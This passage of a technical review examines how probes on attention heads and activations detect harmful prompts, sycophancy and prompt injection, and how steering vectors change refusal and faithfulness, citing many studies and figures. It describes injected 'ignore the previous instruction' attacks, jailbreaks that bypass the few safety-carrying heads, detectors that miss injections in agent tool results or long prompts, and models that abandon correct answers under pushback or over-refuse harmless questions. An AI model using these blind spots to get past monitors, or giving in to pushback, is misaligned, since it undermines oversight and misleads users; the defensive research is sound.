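Song and colleagues settled on head outputs for AISA after fitting linear classifiers at 15 positions in every layer of an uncensored Llama-3.1-8B, a version fine-tuned for helpfulness without safety data. At most positions, the classifiers separated harmful from harmless prompts at least as well as dedicated guard models. Head outputs had the lowest accuracy of the 15 positions when averaged over all heads, but the highest when only the best heads counted. The method therefore depends on choosing heads well. It has four steps:

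1. **Collect prompts.** The dataset combines nine kinds of jailbreak, forbidden questions paired with harmless ones that sound alarming, and two existing jailbreak collections. Besides the training prompts, about 3,000 are for choosing heads and another 3,000 for testing.
2. **Fit the classifiers.** Each classifier reads its head's output at the last token before the reply, which belongs to the chat template and not to the user's text. In Llama-3.1-8B, that means 1,024 classifiers, each reading 128 numbers.
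3. **Choose the heads.** AISA averages the probabilities from the 16 most accurate heads into one risk score.
4. **Adjust the output scores.** These scores (logits) are the numbers that the model converts into probabilities for the next token. If the risk is 0.4 or less, AISA leaves them alone. Between 0.4 and 0.85, it shifts them towards a stock refusal, more strongly as the risk rises. From 0.85, it forces the refusal. Unlike a steering vector, it never edits an activation.

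Song and colleagues read the last token because the chosen heads' predictions fluctuate over the closing template tokens of a harmful prompt and then converge at the end. They saw no such convergence on harmless prompts.

Song and colleagues tested detection on 13 datasets, but five are the training mixture and its four sources. The table gives the average accuracy (%) on the other eight and the separate accuracies for three of them. Jailbreak-Classifier is a fine-tuned text classifier. Song and colleagues trained the competing methods on AISA's prompts where they could.

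| Detector | Average of eight | XSTest | HarmBench | AEGIS-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISA on Llama-2-13B | 94.0 | 95.1 | 99.0 | 75.3 |
| AISA on Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1 | 92.9 | 98.5 | 72.2 |
| AISA on Qwen3-8B | 92.8 | 93.8 | 99.5 | 72.5 |
| AISA on Mistral-7B | 92.3 | 93.3 | 99.0 | 71.7 |
| AISA on GPT-OSS-20B | 91.0 | 88.9 | 97.5 | 69.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 94.0 | 90.9 | 100.0 | 79.9 |
| Jailbreak-Classifier | 83.9 | 64.2 | 98.0 | 59.3 |

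AISA matched GPT-5-mini with 16 small classifiers, which is impressive. The HarmBench results are weak evidence that the heads detect more than wording, since the text classifier caught 98% of the same prompts. XSTest is more informative because its harmless questions contain alarming words, and AISA led the text classifier there by 25 to 31 points. The results on AEGIS-2, a manually labelled collection, are less encouraging. Roughly half of its test set is harmful, so guessing would score about 50%, and AISA reached 70% to 75%. Song and colleagues also say they can't guarantee that the test sets are fully independent of the training data.

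As a defence, AISA lowered the average harmfulness of an uncensored Mistral-7B's replies to HarmBench from 3.07 to 1.05 on a scale from 1 to 5. On two models, scores on tests of knowledge, reading and mathematics hardly changed. However, AISA's behaviour depends a good deal on its thresholds. On Llama-3.1-8B, lowering the first threshold from 0.4 to 0.15 increased the number of harmless XSTest questions the model refused from 14 to 47 out of 250.

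### Sycophancy heads

Interventions can also target head outputs. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied models that answer a question correctly and then abandon the answer when the user writes something like "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" They fitted probes throughout Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, then steered each model along the probes' directions. In Gemma, a probe on the residual stream was 99.6% accurate. Only a few heads, mostly in the middle layers, predicted sycophancy well.

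Those few heads were nevertheless the best place to steer. The table shows the percentage of initially correct answers that each model abandoned.

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |
| Probe direction, selected heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Random direction, heads | 45.1 | 42.7 |

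A random push (last row) accounted for 9 points of the 26.7-point improvement on Llama, so the probe cannot be credited with all of it. Steering the residual stream did no better than that random push, even though the probe was accurate there. The gains also shrank on other questions. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, steering Llama's heads cut the rate from 63.9% to 58.8%, and instructing the model to stay truthful cut it to 58.3%.

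Genadi and colleagues also compared the attention weights of the 32 most predictive heads with those of the 32 least predictive. The most predictive heads put most of their weight on the user's objection and the model's own capitulation, which may help explain why they carry the signal. The researchers suggest that steering works by reducing the weight on those passages, but steering adds a vector to a head's output after the head has applied its weights, so it doesn't change them.

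*From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) made a similar comparison for 64 heads, found by measuring each head's effect on the model's output. The paper also disabled the heads and measured what changed, because researchers dispute whether attention weights explain behaviour at all.

### Detecting prompt injection from attention weights

Attention weights are a more natural signal for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material the model processes, such as an email. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko et al., 2024) found that during such an attack some heads shift their attention from the original instruction to the injected one. Its detector measures the share of the last token's attention that goes to the original instruction, averaged over selected heads, and flags the input if this "focus score" is low.

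In the three-token example, "Translate" is the instruction and the rest is data, so the focus score is 0.67. If an attacker replaced "good" with a token whose key had a dot product of 8 with the query, the score would drop to 0.12.

To choose the heads, Hung and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences, then made attacked copies by appending an order to ignore the previous instruction. With $\mu$ and $\sigma$ as the mean and standard deviation of a head's attention to the instruction, they kept the head only if

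$$\mu_{\text{normal}} - 4\sigma_{\text{normal}} > \mu_{\text{attack}} + 4\sigma_{\text{attack}}$$

On Llama-3-8B, the selection kept about 0.3% of attention heads. These heads gave an AUC of 0.986 on the deepset prompt injection dataset, compared with 0.821 for all heads together. Across five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, with heads selected separately for each model, the AUC was at least 0.97 on both benchmarks. Hung and colleagues concluded that the selected heads work across datasets and that the length of the data hardly matters.

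Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested that conclusion on agents, which call tools and read long, structured results such as bank records. With heads chosen on the synthetic sentences, the average AUC was 0.97 on deepset but 0.57 on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides injections in tool results. The AgentDojo figure is rough because it comes from only 51 samples, but the focus scores of clean and attacked inputs largely overlapped.

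Their replacement, AttnDA, uses all the heads and gives each a weight of roughly

$$w = \frac{\mu_{\text{attack}} - \mu_{\text{normal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{attack}} + \sigma^2_{\text{normal}}}$$

AttnDA gives a head more weight if the gap between its averages is large compared with the spread. The weight can be positive, so AttnDA can use heads that attend more to the instruction during an attack, which Attention Tracker discards. On AgentDojo, 41.7% of the heads in Qwen2-1.5B did this. When Kawasaki and Lee trained both methods on AgentDojo, AttnDA had an average AUC of 0.94 and Attention Tracker 0.62. AttnDA trained on other data scored only 0.62 to 0.65 on AgentDojo.

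This seems to be because agent tasks involve different heads. In Qwen2-1.5B, AttnDA's weights for AgentDojo had a cosine similarity of only 0.06 to 0.17 with its weights for the other datasets, while the weights from two resamples of AgentDojo had a similarity of 0.80. The useful heads differed even though the model was the same, which is a problem for the premise that a signal holds on new inputs.

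Attention weights transferred between datasets better than activations did. Averaged over every pairing of different training and test sets, the AUC was 0.79 for AttnDA, 0.75 for Attention Tracker and 0.58 for a probe on the last layer. Kawasaki and Lee suggest that attention weights hold less information about particular keywords, which would make them harder to overfit. That is plausible, though a probe on a middle layer might have done better. Reading the attention weights also used more memory. At 2,048 tokens, it raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes, compared with 2.2 for the probe, because their software stored every head's full table of weights. Keeping only the last token's row would use less.

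### What carries over to another model

Only the procedure for selecting heads can be reused on a model with a different layout, not the list of positions it selected. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads and Llama-2-13B has 40 layers of 40, and each head outputs 128 numbers. GPT-OSS-20B has 24 layers of 64 heads, and each head outputs 64 numbers. A position in layer 30 of either Llama model therefore doesn't exist in GPT-OSS-20B, and a classifier built for 128 inputs won't work on any of its heads.

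Even if two models have identical layouts, their heads may not correspond if they were trained separately, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Head 7 in one model may do the job of head 3 in the other, or a job that no head in the other does. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-style models repeatedly from different random starting points. They compared attention weights to match each head to the most similar one in the same layer of another run. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity of these best matches was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers matched worst, which is where AISA and the sycophancy study found most of their useful heads. The largest model had only 124 million parameters, so the figures may not hold for larger ones. Bali and colleagues also found that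 the residual stream was more stable than the heads, but their measure ignores rotations, so a probe direction may still not carry over between runs.

Even on a single model, the list of heads depends on the method used to rank them. *REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ranked the heads of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for truthfulness with its own method and with ordinary linear probes, and the two lists of 48 heads barely overlapped.

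Reusing a list of safety-relevant heads is most plausible on a fine-tuned successor, which keeps the original model's layout and most of what it learned. Zhou and colleagues found that the ten most safety-relevant heads overlapped substantially between Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b, two fine-tuned versions of the same base model. Song and colleagues refitted AISA's classifiers on several variants of Llama-3.1-8B and found that many of the new weight vectors resembled the old ones, with cosine similarities above 0.265. They take this as proof of a safety awareness that comes from pretraining and survives fine-tuning.

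That reading is too strong. In 128 dimensions, a cosine similarity of 0.265 is higher than chance would normally produce, but the two vectors are still about 75 degrees apart. A direction that tracked harmful vocabulary could survive fine-tuning just as well. The selected heads were also in higher layers in the strongly safety-aligned models.

Further training can change which heads matter. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) describes a training method that spreads safety behaviour over more heads, because jailbreaks often work by bypassing the few that carry it. Fine-tuning also changes some heads more than others. In *Erased but Recoverable* (2026), a study of removing concepts from models, the 30 heads selected for stability drifted less than 30 random ones, though the ranges partly overlapped.

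None of this tests a detector, and no published study appears to have taken a fixed list of heads with its fitted classifiers, fine-tuned the model, and measured the same detector again. Until someone runs that test, an operator who updates a model has no good evidence that the old heads still work.

### Why head signals need random controls

Choosing the best of many heads can produce a good score by luck. Suppose that none of a model's 1,024 heads carries any information about harm, and a builder ranks them on 100 validation prompts, half of them harmful. A typical head would score within about 5 points of 50%, but the best would reach about 66%. With AISA's roughly 2,800 validation prompts, the best would reach only 53%, so luck can't explain its results. A builder can measure how much accuracy the selection creates by itself by shuffling the labels and repeating the whole selection, though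 this doesn't reveal reliance on wording. Fitting classifiers to 16 randomly drawn heads tests whether the chosen heads are better than others.

The forum post *Zero-Shot Alignment* attaches a small adapter with two attention heads to the frozen model Phi-2. One head uses softmax, and the other uses a sigmoid, which scores each token separately, so its weights don't have to add up to one. The adapter subtracts one head's output from the other's, and the size of the difference serves as a warning score.

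The author then tried the untrained adapter, with random weights. In a simulated power grid, the model followed disguised orders to cut power to places such as housing for the elderly, and the sigmoid head gave warning signals on 14 of 17 harmful steps. The author reports clearer results on a Qwen model and concludes that the architecture itself exposes warnings the model is suppressing.

The post gives no comparison with harmless steps, so it hasn't measured the separation it claims between harmful and harmless steps. A signal that fired at random 82% of the time would do equally well on those 17 harmful steps.

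Even a real separation wouldn't support the author's explanation, because an untrained head still processes the trained model's activations. If its random queries and keys are small, its attention weights are nearly equal, and its output is roughly a random projection of the average activation. Random projections can separate sets of prompts that differ in wording, as Al Zami and colleagues found with 1,000 random directions. A proper test would run the adapter with many random initialisations on matched harmful and harmless orders, alongside plain random projections of the same activations. If the projections separated the orders equally well, the two opposing heads would add nothing.

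## Steering: changing behaviour by editing activations

Steering edits a model's activations to change its behaviour, whereas a detector only produces a score that something else must act on. The fifth premise is that such an edit changes behaviour as intended and does no harm elsewhere. Researchers can test this on a fixed model, which rules out fine-tuning or a change of model as the cause of a failure.

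### Adding a vector and scaling a component

Most steering methods simply add a vector at a chosen layer, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$. Others scale the part of the activation that already lies along $v$:

$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\,\frac{h \cdot v}{v \cdot v}\,v$$

The fraction measures how much of $v$ the activation contains. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 1.5 increases that component by 50%. Addition moves every activation by the same amount, while scaling has a larger effect on activations that already have a large component along $v$.

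Using $v$ = (3, 1) from the earlier example, suppose the model refuses whenever the score along $v$ reaches 14. A harmful request with the activation (3, 2) scores 11, so the model answers it. To make the model more cautious, the operator adds half of $v$. The activation becomes (4.5, 2.5), the score rises to 16 and the model refuses. The harmless prompt at (1, 2) goes from 5 to 10, and the model still answers. But the harmless prompt at (3, 4) goes from 13 to 18, so the model now refuses a question it used to answer. Scaling with $\gamma$ = 1.5 instead gives scores of 16.5, 7.5 and 19.5, so the three outcomes are the same.

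Adding half of $v$ to every prompt has the same effect here as lowering the refusal cut-off from 14 to 9. The prompts stay in the same order, so the model refuses more readily without getting better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. A real model has more layers after the edit, which might process the two kinds of prompt differently.

Conditional steering avoids some of the unwanted refusals by acting only when a detector fires:

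$$h' = \begin{cases} h + \alpha v & \text{if } s(h) > \tau \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $s$ is the detector's score and $\tau$ is its threshold. In the example, a detector that reads along (1, −1) gives the harmful request a score of 1 and both harmless prompts −1, so with $\tau$ = 0 only the harmful request gets the push. SCANS, the method for reducing false refusals described earlier, uses a similar check to decide whether to add or subtract its vector. But steering now depends on the detector. If the detector has 80% recall, one harmful request in five gets no extra caution, so the fifth premise can't hold unless the first two do.

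### Choosing the strength and the layer

Steering strengths are hard to compare across models and methods. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards refusal with vectors scaled to length one, using strengths of 100 on Gemma-2-9B, 15 on Qwen-7B and 2.5 on Llama-3-8B. Bajwa and Poesio make strengths comparable by defining one unit as the shift from the average activation without a behaviour to the average with it. Wang and colleagues, who steer attention heads, multiply each head's shift by the spread of that head's activations.

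Steering has to be strong enough to change behaviour without making the text incoherent, and the range of strengths that achieves both can be narrow. When Bajwa and Poesio used a difference-of-means vector to steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards sycophancy on arithmetic questions, half a unit left its replies about as candid as before. One unit raised the sycophancy score from about 1 to 9.4 out of 10, but coherence fell to 4.2, from 9.2 at half a unit. At two units, coherence was 1.0, the bottom of the scale.

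The builder also has to choose which layers to edit. Joad and colleagues edited a single layer, while Bajwa and Poesio edited five consecutive layers, each with its own direction, because they found the effect spread across neighbouring layers. Testing probes takes little compute, but using the layer where a probe works best assumes that editing will also work well there.

### Reading and writing are different claims

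Showing that scores along a direction predict a behaviour establishes a correlation, but not that adding the direction to the model's activations will cause the behaviour. Similarly, evidence that adding the direction causes the behaviour doesn't establish that scores along it predict the behaviour.

In the four-prompt example, the direction (1, −1) gave the cleanest classification, but the model refuses according to the score along (3, 1). To make it refuse the prompt at (1, 2), the operator can add 0.9 of (3, 1) and reach (3.7, 2.9), close to the harmful prompt at (4, 3). Reaching the same score by moving along (1, −1) requires a change more than twice as long, which ends at (5.5, −2.5). None of the four prompts has an activation near that point, and the later layers of a real model might not handle it sensibly.

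Sadeghi and Becker had found that the best steering directions lie closer to the difference of means than the best reading directions do. Bajwa and Poesio tested this difference more broadly in October 2026, on one model and three behaviours: deception, awareness that a situation is high-stakes, and sycophancy. They combined two estimators (logistic regression and the difference of means) with last-token, mean and attention pooling, which gave five probes. They used all five as detectors and the three that didn't rely on the last token alone as steering vectors. The table shows which probes worked best on conversations from outside the training data and gives the AUC for detection.

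| Behaviour | Best detector | Best steering vector | Detection layer | Steering layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Logistic regression, mean pooling (0.722) | Difference of means | 12 | 11–15 |
| High stakes | Logistic regression, mean pooling (0.774) | Difference of means | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | Difference of means, last token (0.879) | Logistic regression, attention pooling | 19 | 6–10 |

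For deception and high stakes, logistic regression was best at detection and the difference of means was best at steering. The pattern reversed for sycophancy, perhaps more because of the training data than the behaviour itself. The sycophantic and candid replies shared a template and differed mainly in the final word, so averaging over all the tokens diluted the difference, while attention pooling could concentrate on that word. Bajwa and Poesio never steered with the last-token difference of means, although it was the best detector of sycophancy, so it is unclear whether it would have restored the usual pattern.

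The best detection layer also differed from the steering block, coming nine or ten layers later for high stakes and sycophancy. Both layers were chosen using the difference of means, which slightly favours that method, but this bias can't easily explain so large a gap.

Bajwa and Poesio measured the effect of steering in two ways, and the results often disagreed. For the main measure, the model reads a conversation in which the assistant doesn't show the behaviour, while the vector acts on that conversation's tokens. It then answers whether the behaviour was present. If $D$ is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", the effect is

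$$\frac{D_{\text{steered}} - D_{\text{absent}}}{D_{\text{present}} - D_{\text{absent}}}$$

where $D_{\text{absent}}$ and $D_{\text{present}}$ come from unsteered conversations without and with the behaviour. An effect of 1 means that steering moved the model's verdict by the whole difference between the two. For the other measure, the model writes its own reply under steering, and a separate language model scores that reply from 1 to 10.

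On new high-stakes conversations, adding two units of the difference-of-means vector had an effect of 1.34 on the verdict, compared with 0.68 and 0.32 for the two logistic regression vectors. The score for the replies rose only from 1.67 to 2.38. Steering for deception also changed the verdicts but hardly changed the replies. On conversations like those in the training data, however, the high-stakes vector raised the score for the replies from 4.08 to 7.54.

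A builder who looked only at the model's verdicts would have concluded that these vectors worked, but most of the reply scores show no large change. Those scores are rough, since each comes from 24 replies and a judge that nobody checked against human ratings. Every conversation also lacked the behaviour at the start, so the experiment tested how well the vectors induce deception or sycophancy. It did not test how well they suppress it, which is the aim of most safety uses.

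### How often a vector pushes the wrong way

An average effect can hide many individual failures. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, counted them on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. One question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. Braun built a separate difference-of-means vector for each set from 250 examples, added it at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, and tested it on 500 new questions of the same kind. The measure is the model's preference, in logits, for the answer that shows the target behaviour:

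$$m = \text{logit}(\text{target answer}) - \text{logit}(\text{other answer})$$

Steering lowered $m$, the opposite of the intended effect, on about a third of all questions. The share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour, and at 50% steering is as likely to lower $m$ on a given question as to raise it.

Tan and colleagues had reported the same problem in 2024. According to Braun, they found that reliability depended heavily on the behaviour, some behaviours couldn't be steered at all, and vectors often generalised poorly when the prompt changed. Braun tried to explain why reliability differs between behaviours, and found two properties of the training activations that predict these differences.

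One is how well the training pairs agree. Each pair is the same question with the two possible answers, and the steering vector is the average of the differences within pairs. In the four-prompt example, pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one gives a difference of (3, 1) both times, so the average matches both exactly. If the differences were (3, 4) and (3, −4), each would have length 5, but their average would be (3, 0), with length 3, because the vertical parts cancel. The vector would then describe neither pair well. In Braun's data, the individual differences were about twice as long as their average for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. A ratio of two corresponds to a typical angle of about 60 degrees between a pair's difference and the steering vector, so even the best vectors matched their pairs only roughly.

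The other predictor is how far apart the two classes lie along the vector:

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)/2}}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each class's scores. For the least steerable behaviours, the two classes overlapped heavily. A logistic regression could usually still separate them along another direction, which again shows that a model can hold readable information about a behaviour that a simple push doesn't control.

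Better training prompts didn't solve the problem. Braun tried seven formats, some with instructions or worked examples. The resulting vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but they steered about equally well on average and mostly succeeded and failed on the same behaviours. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), which covers the same comparison, reports that steering pushed between 29% and 43% of questions the wrong way, depending on the format.

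Braun concludes that some behaviours don't correspond to a single direction, which fits the results. Adding instructions to the training prompts made the pairs agree much more closely, and with some formats ten pairs were enough for a nearly stable vector, but steering became no more reliable. Close agreement can apparently come from the shared instruction as well as from the behaviour, so a builder can use it to compare behaviours within one prompt format, but not to confirm that a vector will steer reliably. The failure rates also come from one 7-billion-parameter model released in 2023, and a small fall in $m$ doesn't necessarily change the model's answer.

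### When the setting matters more than the vector

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* that replacing an unreliable vector with a better one may not help. They studied models that reason in writing before they answer. Each question included a hint towards a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. The vector was meant to make the model mention the hint in its reasoning, which would help anyone who monitors a model by reading what it writes.

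Steering worked reliably on only the largest of the three models, Gemma-3-12B, and the effect there varied with the question set. The share of answers that mentioned the professor hint rose by 26 percentage points on MMLU (general knowledge), by 10 on BBH (reasoning puzzles) and by 6 on GPQA (graduate-level science). The GPQA figure is a net result, because 22% of answers began to mention the hint and 16% stopped, and those losses matter as much as the gains to someone who relies on the written reasoning.

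Nguyen and colleagues then built vectors with one type of hint or question and applied them to another. A vector's effect in the new setting correlated strongly with how well that setting responded to its own vector (0.87 across hints and 0.97 across sets of questions), but only weakly with how well the vector had worked in its original setting (0.11 and 0.22). Four ways of building the vector gave similar results, including one whose target text named no particular hint.

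A vector can transfer well and still do little if the new setting barely responds to any vector. The exact correlations deserve some caution because Nguyen and colleagues measured the two effects in each new setting on the same questions, which inflates the agreement. The agreement fell when they used separate halves of the questions, though they attribute what remained of the gap to small samples. They also chose a different layer for each setting, so a set of questions that seemed resistant might just have had a badly chosen layer.

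That last possibility is serious, because the layer chosen for steering was the one where a probe best predicted whether the model would mention the hint. The Llama results suggest that the best layer for probing can be far from the best layer for steering. Across the four hints on GPQA, the probe's AUC showed no relationship with the steering effect in any of the three models.

Steering had a large effect in the cases where it worked. When Gemma-3-12B chose the hinted answer on MMLU, it followed the hint without mentioning it 31% of the time before steering and 5% after. It chose that answer about as often (32% before, 35% after), so the vector seems to have made the model more open about the hint without making it much more suggestible. However, steering also lowered accuracy on the same questions by 7 percentage points and, on GPQA, raised the share of repetitive or incoherent reasoning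 by 2 to 3 points.

### Several refusal directions, one control

Models refuse for different reasons, so refusal seems a good candidate for precise steering. A separate vector for each reason might make a model more careful about crime without making it more reluctant to discuss medicine. Joad and colleagues built 11 such vectors from prompts that call for different kinds of refusal, including hate speech, help with crime, unqualified professional advice, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as a person. On Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of vectors had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and some were nearly orthogonal.

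They tested each vector on 100 harmful prompts, which the model should refuse, and 100 harmless ones. They chose the prompts so that the unsteered model handled exactly half of each kind correctly. Its accuracy, refusal rate on harmful prompts and over-refusal rate (the share of harmless prompts it refused) therefore all started at 50%. The table gives the range, in per cent, across the 11 vectors after steering towards refusal.

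| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 92–100 | 93–100 | 49–51.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 65–100 | 70–100 | 47.5–52 |
| Qwen-7B | 50–97 | 47–100 | 47.5–53.5 |

Steering barely changed accuracy because it corrected the models' mistakes on harmful prompts but created about as many new ones on harmless prompts, as in the example where the push amounted to a lower cut-off. At these strengths the models refused almost everything, which would make any two vectors look alike, but Joad and colleagues also report refusals rising together on harmful and harmless prompts at weaker settings. The wording of the refusals did depend on the vector. A vector built from requests that treat the model as a person produced refusals stressing that it isn't human, while one built from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion.

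These different directions may have the same effect because vectors in a high-dimensional space can differ a great deal and still share a large component. If 11 vectors of equal length all had a cosine similarity of 0.5 with one another, each would have a similarity of 0.74 with their average. Joad and colleagues found evidence of a shared core using sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break an activation into many features, of which only a few are active at once. A small set of features recurred across all 11 kinds of refusal, alongside others specific to one topic or style. Pushing activations along the ten features most related to a given kind of refusal raised both refusal rates again, while randomly chosen features had much weaker effects.

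A vector's label is a poor guide to what it does. An operator who adds a "crime" vector to every prompt will probably get a model that refuses more requests of every kind. To limit the extra refusals to crime, the operator needs a separate way to detect which prompts are about crime.

### Side effects on other behaviour

The damage can also reach behaviour that has no obvious link to the target. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and measured the effects on 17 datasets. They summarise the side effects, which they call entanglement, as

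$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}$$

where $y_d$ is the model's score on dataset $d$ and the sum covers the $n$ datasets that don't test the target behaviour. If one of ten such scores moves by 30 points and the others stay the same, $E$ is 9.5, so a modest figure can conceal one large change.

Steering did the most damage to social behaviour (such as flattery and the model presenting itself as human) and to moral and political judgement, whatever the researchers steered. The largest average change was more than 10% on Llama and around 5% on the other two models. Reasoning changed by less than 2%. Builders usually check safety by rerunning a few tests of knowledge or mathematics after steering, which can miss the damage because those abilities are the least likely to show it.

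The direction of a side effect could differ between models. Steering against hallucination, in this case answers that contradict the supplied text, made Gemma's political answers more left-leaning and Llama's more right-leaning. Steering also sometimes failed at its main task. On Gemma, four of the five methods had a negative ratio of effectiveness to entanglement ($E$) for hallucination. Since $E$ can't be negative, a negative ratio must mean that the target behaviour itself got worse, although Siu and colleagues interpret it as side effects that outweigh the benefit.

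Two precautions helped: filtering the vectors and steering conditionally. By default, Siu and colleagues rejected candidate vectors that changed the model's next-word probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, side effects often more than doubled. Conditional steering, which they tested without the filter, generally reduced hallucination more than either unconditional version, with only slightly more side effects than the filtered one. It did badly on social bias, probably because the bias questions resembled the ordinary prompts used to set the detector's threshold, so the vector acted too often. One of the worst results also occurred with conditional steering. When Llama was steered to stop contradicting its source text, it gave more biased and less moral answers and became more likely to comply with harmful requests.

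A good score on the target can be misleading too. Wang and colleagues steered the attention heads of Llama-2-7B towards truthfulness with one fixed direction per head. Truthful answers rose from 93.7% to 95.7%, but informative ones fell from 63.0% to 54.9%. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to more refusals such as "I have no comment", which count as true. Their own breakdown doesn't support that, because refusals fell from 36.5% to 30.6% of answers, while other uninformative answers rose from under 1% to about 14%.

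Their alternative to fixed directions, IDEEA, groups each head's activations into clusters and chooses a direction to suit each input. On the same model, one version raised the share of informative answers to 84.8% and left truthfulness almost unchanged at 92.9%. On Llama-3-8B, the other version raised the share of safe replies to toxic prompts from 74.0% to 84.7%, compared with 79.1% for the fixed directions. Both results suggest that applying the same change to every input causes part of the problem. Steering with a sparse autoencoder feature did better on the toxic prompts, at 91.7%, but when the autoencoder method was used to improve truthfulness, it made the same model's answers less informative and slightly less truthful.

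### Less over-refusal with little loss of safety

The best evidence for the fifth premise comes from steering models to stop refusing harmless questions. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé) compared five methods on four models, with 256 training examples. It tested whether steering reduced over-refusal, and whether the models kept their general ability and still refused harmful requests. The table gives the results for the difference-of-means method, as percentages before and after steering. The training data for the vectors came from PHTest, and OR-Bench supplied harder questions from a different source.

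| Model | Harmless questions answered, PHTest | Harmless questions answered, OR-Bench | Safe replies to harmful requests | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84 → 92 | 43 → 58 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 48 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84 → 94 | 52 → 86 | 88 → 86 | 62 → 59 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68 → 100 | 64 → 95 | 95 → 87 | 49 → 50 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63 → 81 | 35 → 54 | 92 → 96 | 29 → 29 |

The gains are large and the losses small. Of the safety losses in the table, only the 8-point drop on Llama-3.2-3B was statistically significant. Goyal and Daumé found no significant loss of general ability except with one method on Qwen, though with 500 test questions they could easily have missed a small loss. A method designed to keep the vector from overlapping with the direction for genuine refusals reduced safety by at most 3 points on any model.

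This result can be reconciled with the finding that refusal vectors act as a single control. The unsteered models gave safe replies to 88% to 97% of the plainly harmful requests, so most of those probably lay well beyond the point at which the models start to refuse, while the harmless questions that sounded alarming lay closer to it. Moving that point slightly can then lead the models to answer many more of the harmless questions but few more of the harmful ones, even if the vector doesn't distinguish between them. Goyal and Daumé also chose the steering strength and position that left the widest gap between the two kinds of prompt on validation data. This selection may have mattered more than how they built the vectors, because leaving harmful examples out of the training data gave similar results.

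The same account suggests that requests near the boundary are the main concern, and resistance to adversarial prompts did fall on all four models.

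## New inputs, same model: long contexts, new datasets and fixed thresholds

The second premise is that a signal still works on new inputs. Even if the model doesn't change, users send prompts unlike the ones a builder collected. Fomin's tests showed that probes that rely on wording lose accuracy on new datasets. Length also causes problems, because real prompts can be thousands of times longer than the training examples. A threshold that suits one kind of harmless traffic can flag far too much of another.

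### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to detect because they look much like ordinary security work. Google has used the findings in probes that run on public versions of Gemini.

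The team trained its probes on about 3,200 prompts, nearly all short, and set the thresholds on other short prompts. It then tested them on nine datasets, including multi-turn conversations, known jailbreaks, harmless security questions that resemble attacks, and very long prompts. No prompt appeared in more than one split. Even for ordinary harmless prompts, the team set thresholds on non-coding prompts and tested on coding ones.

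The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Each consisted of a user's coding question and several whole code repositories. For the long attacks, the team put a harmful request before the code, after it, or just before the last repository.

To choose a threshold, Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted error:

$$E = \frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $e_i$ is the error rate on dataset $i$, meaning the share of harmless prompts flagged or of attacks missed. The weight $w_i$ is 50 for ordinary harmless prompts, 5 for attacks and 2 for harmless security questions. Attacks are rare, so a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. (The published test errors actually match a weight of 2 for attacks, so they penalise misses less than the formula does.)

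The table gives some of the results as percentages. The last row is for a language model that Kramár and colleagues asked to classify each prompt.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean pooling | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 6.18 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 3.53 |
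| Attention probe, maximum at test time | 8.4 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 2.7 | 21.93 |
| Selected probe, rolling windows | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 2.64 |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 2.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 2.04 |

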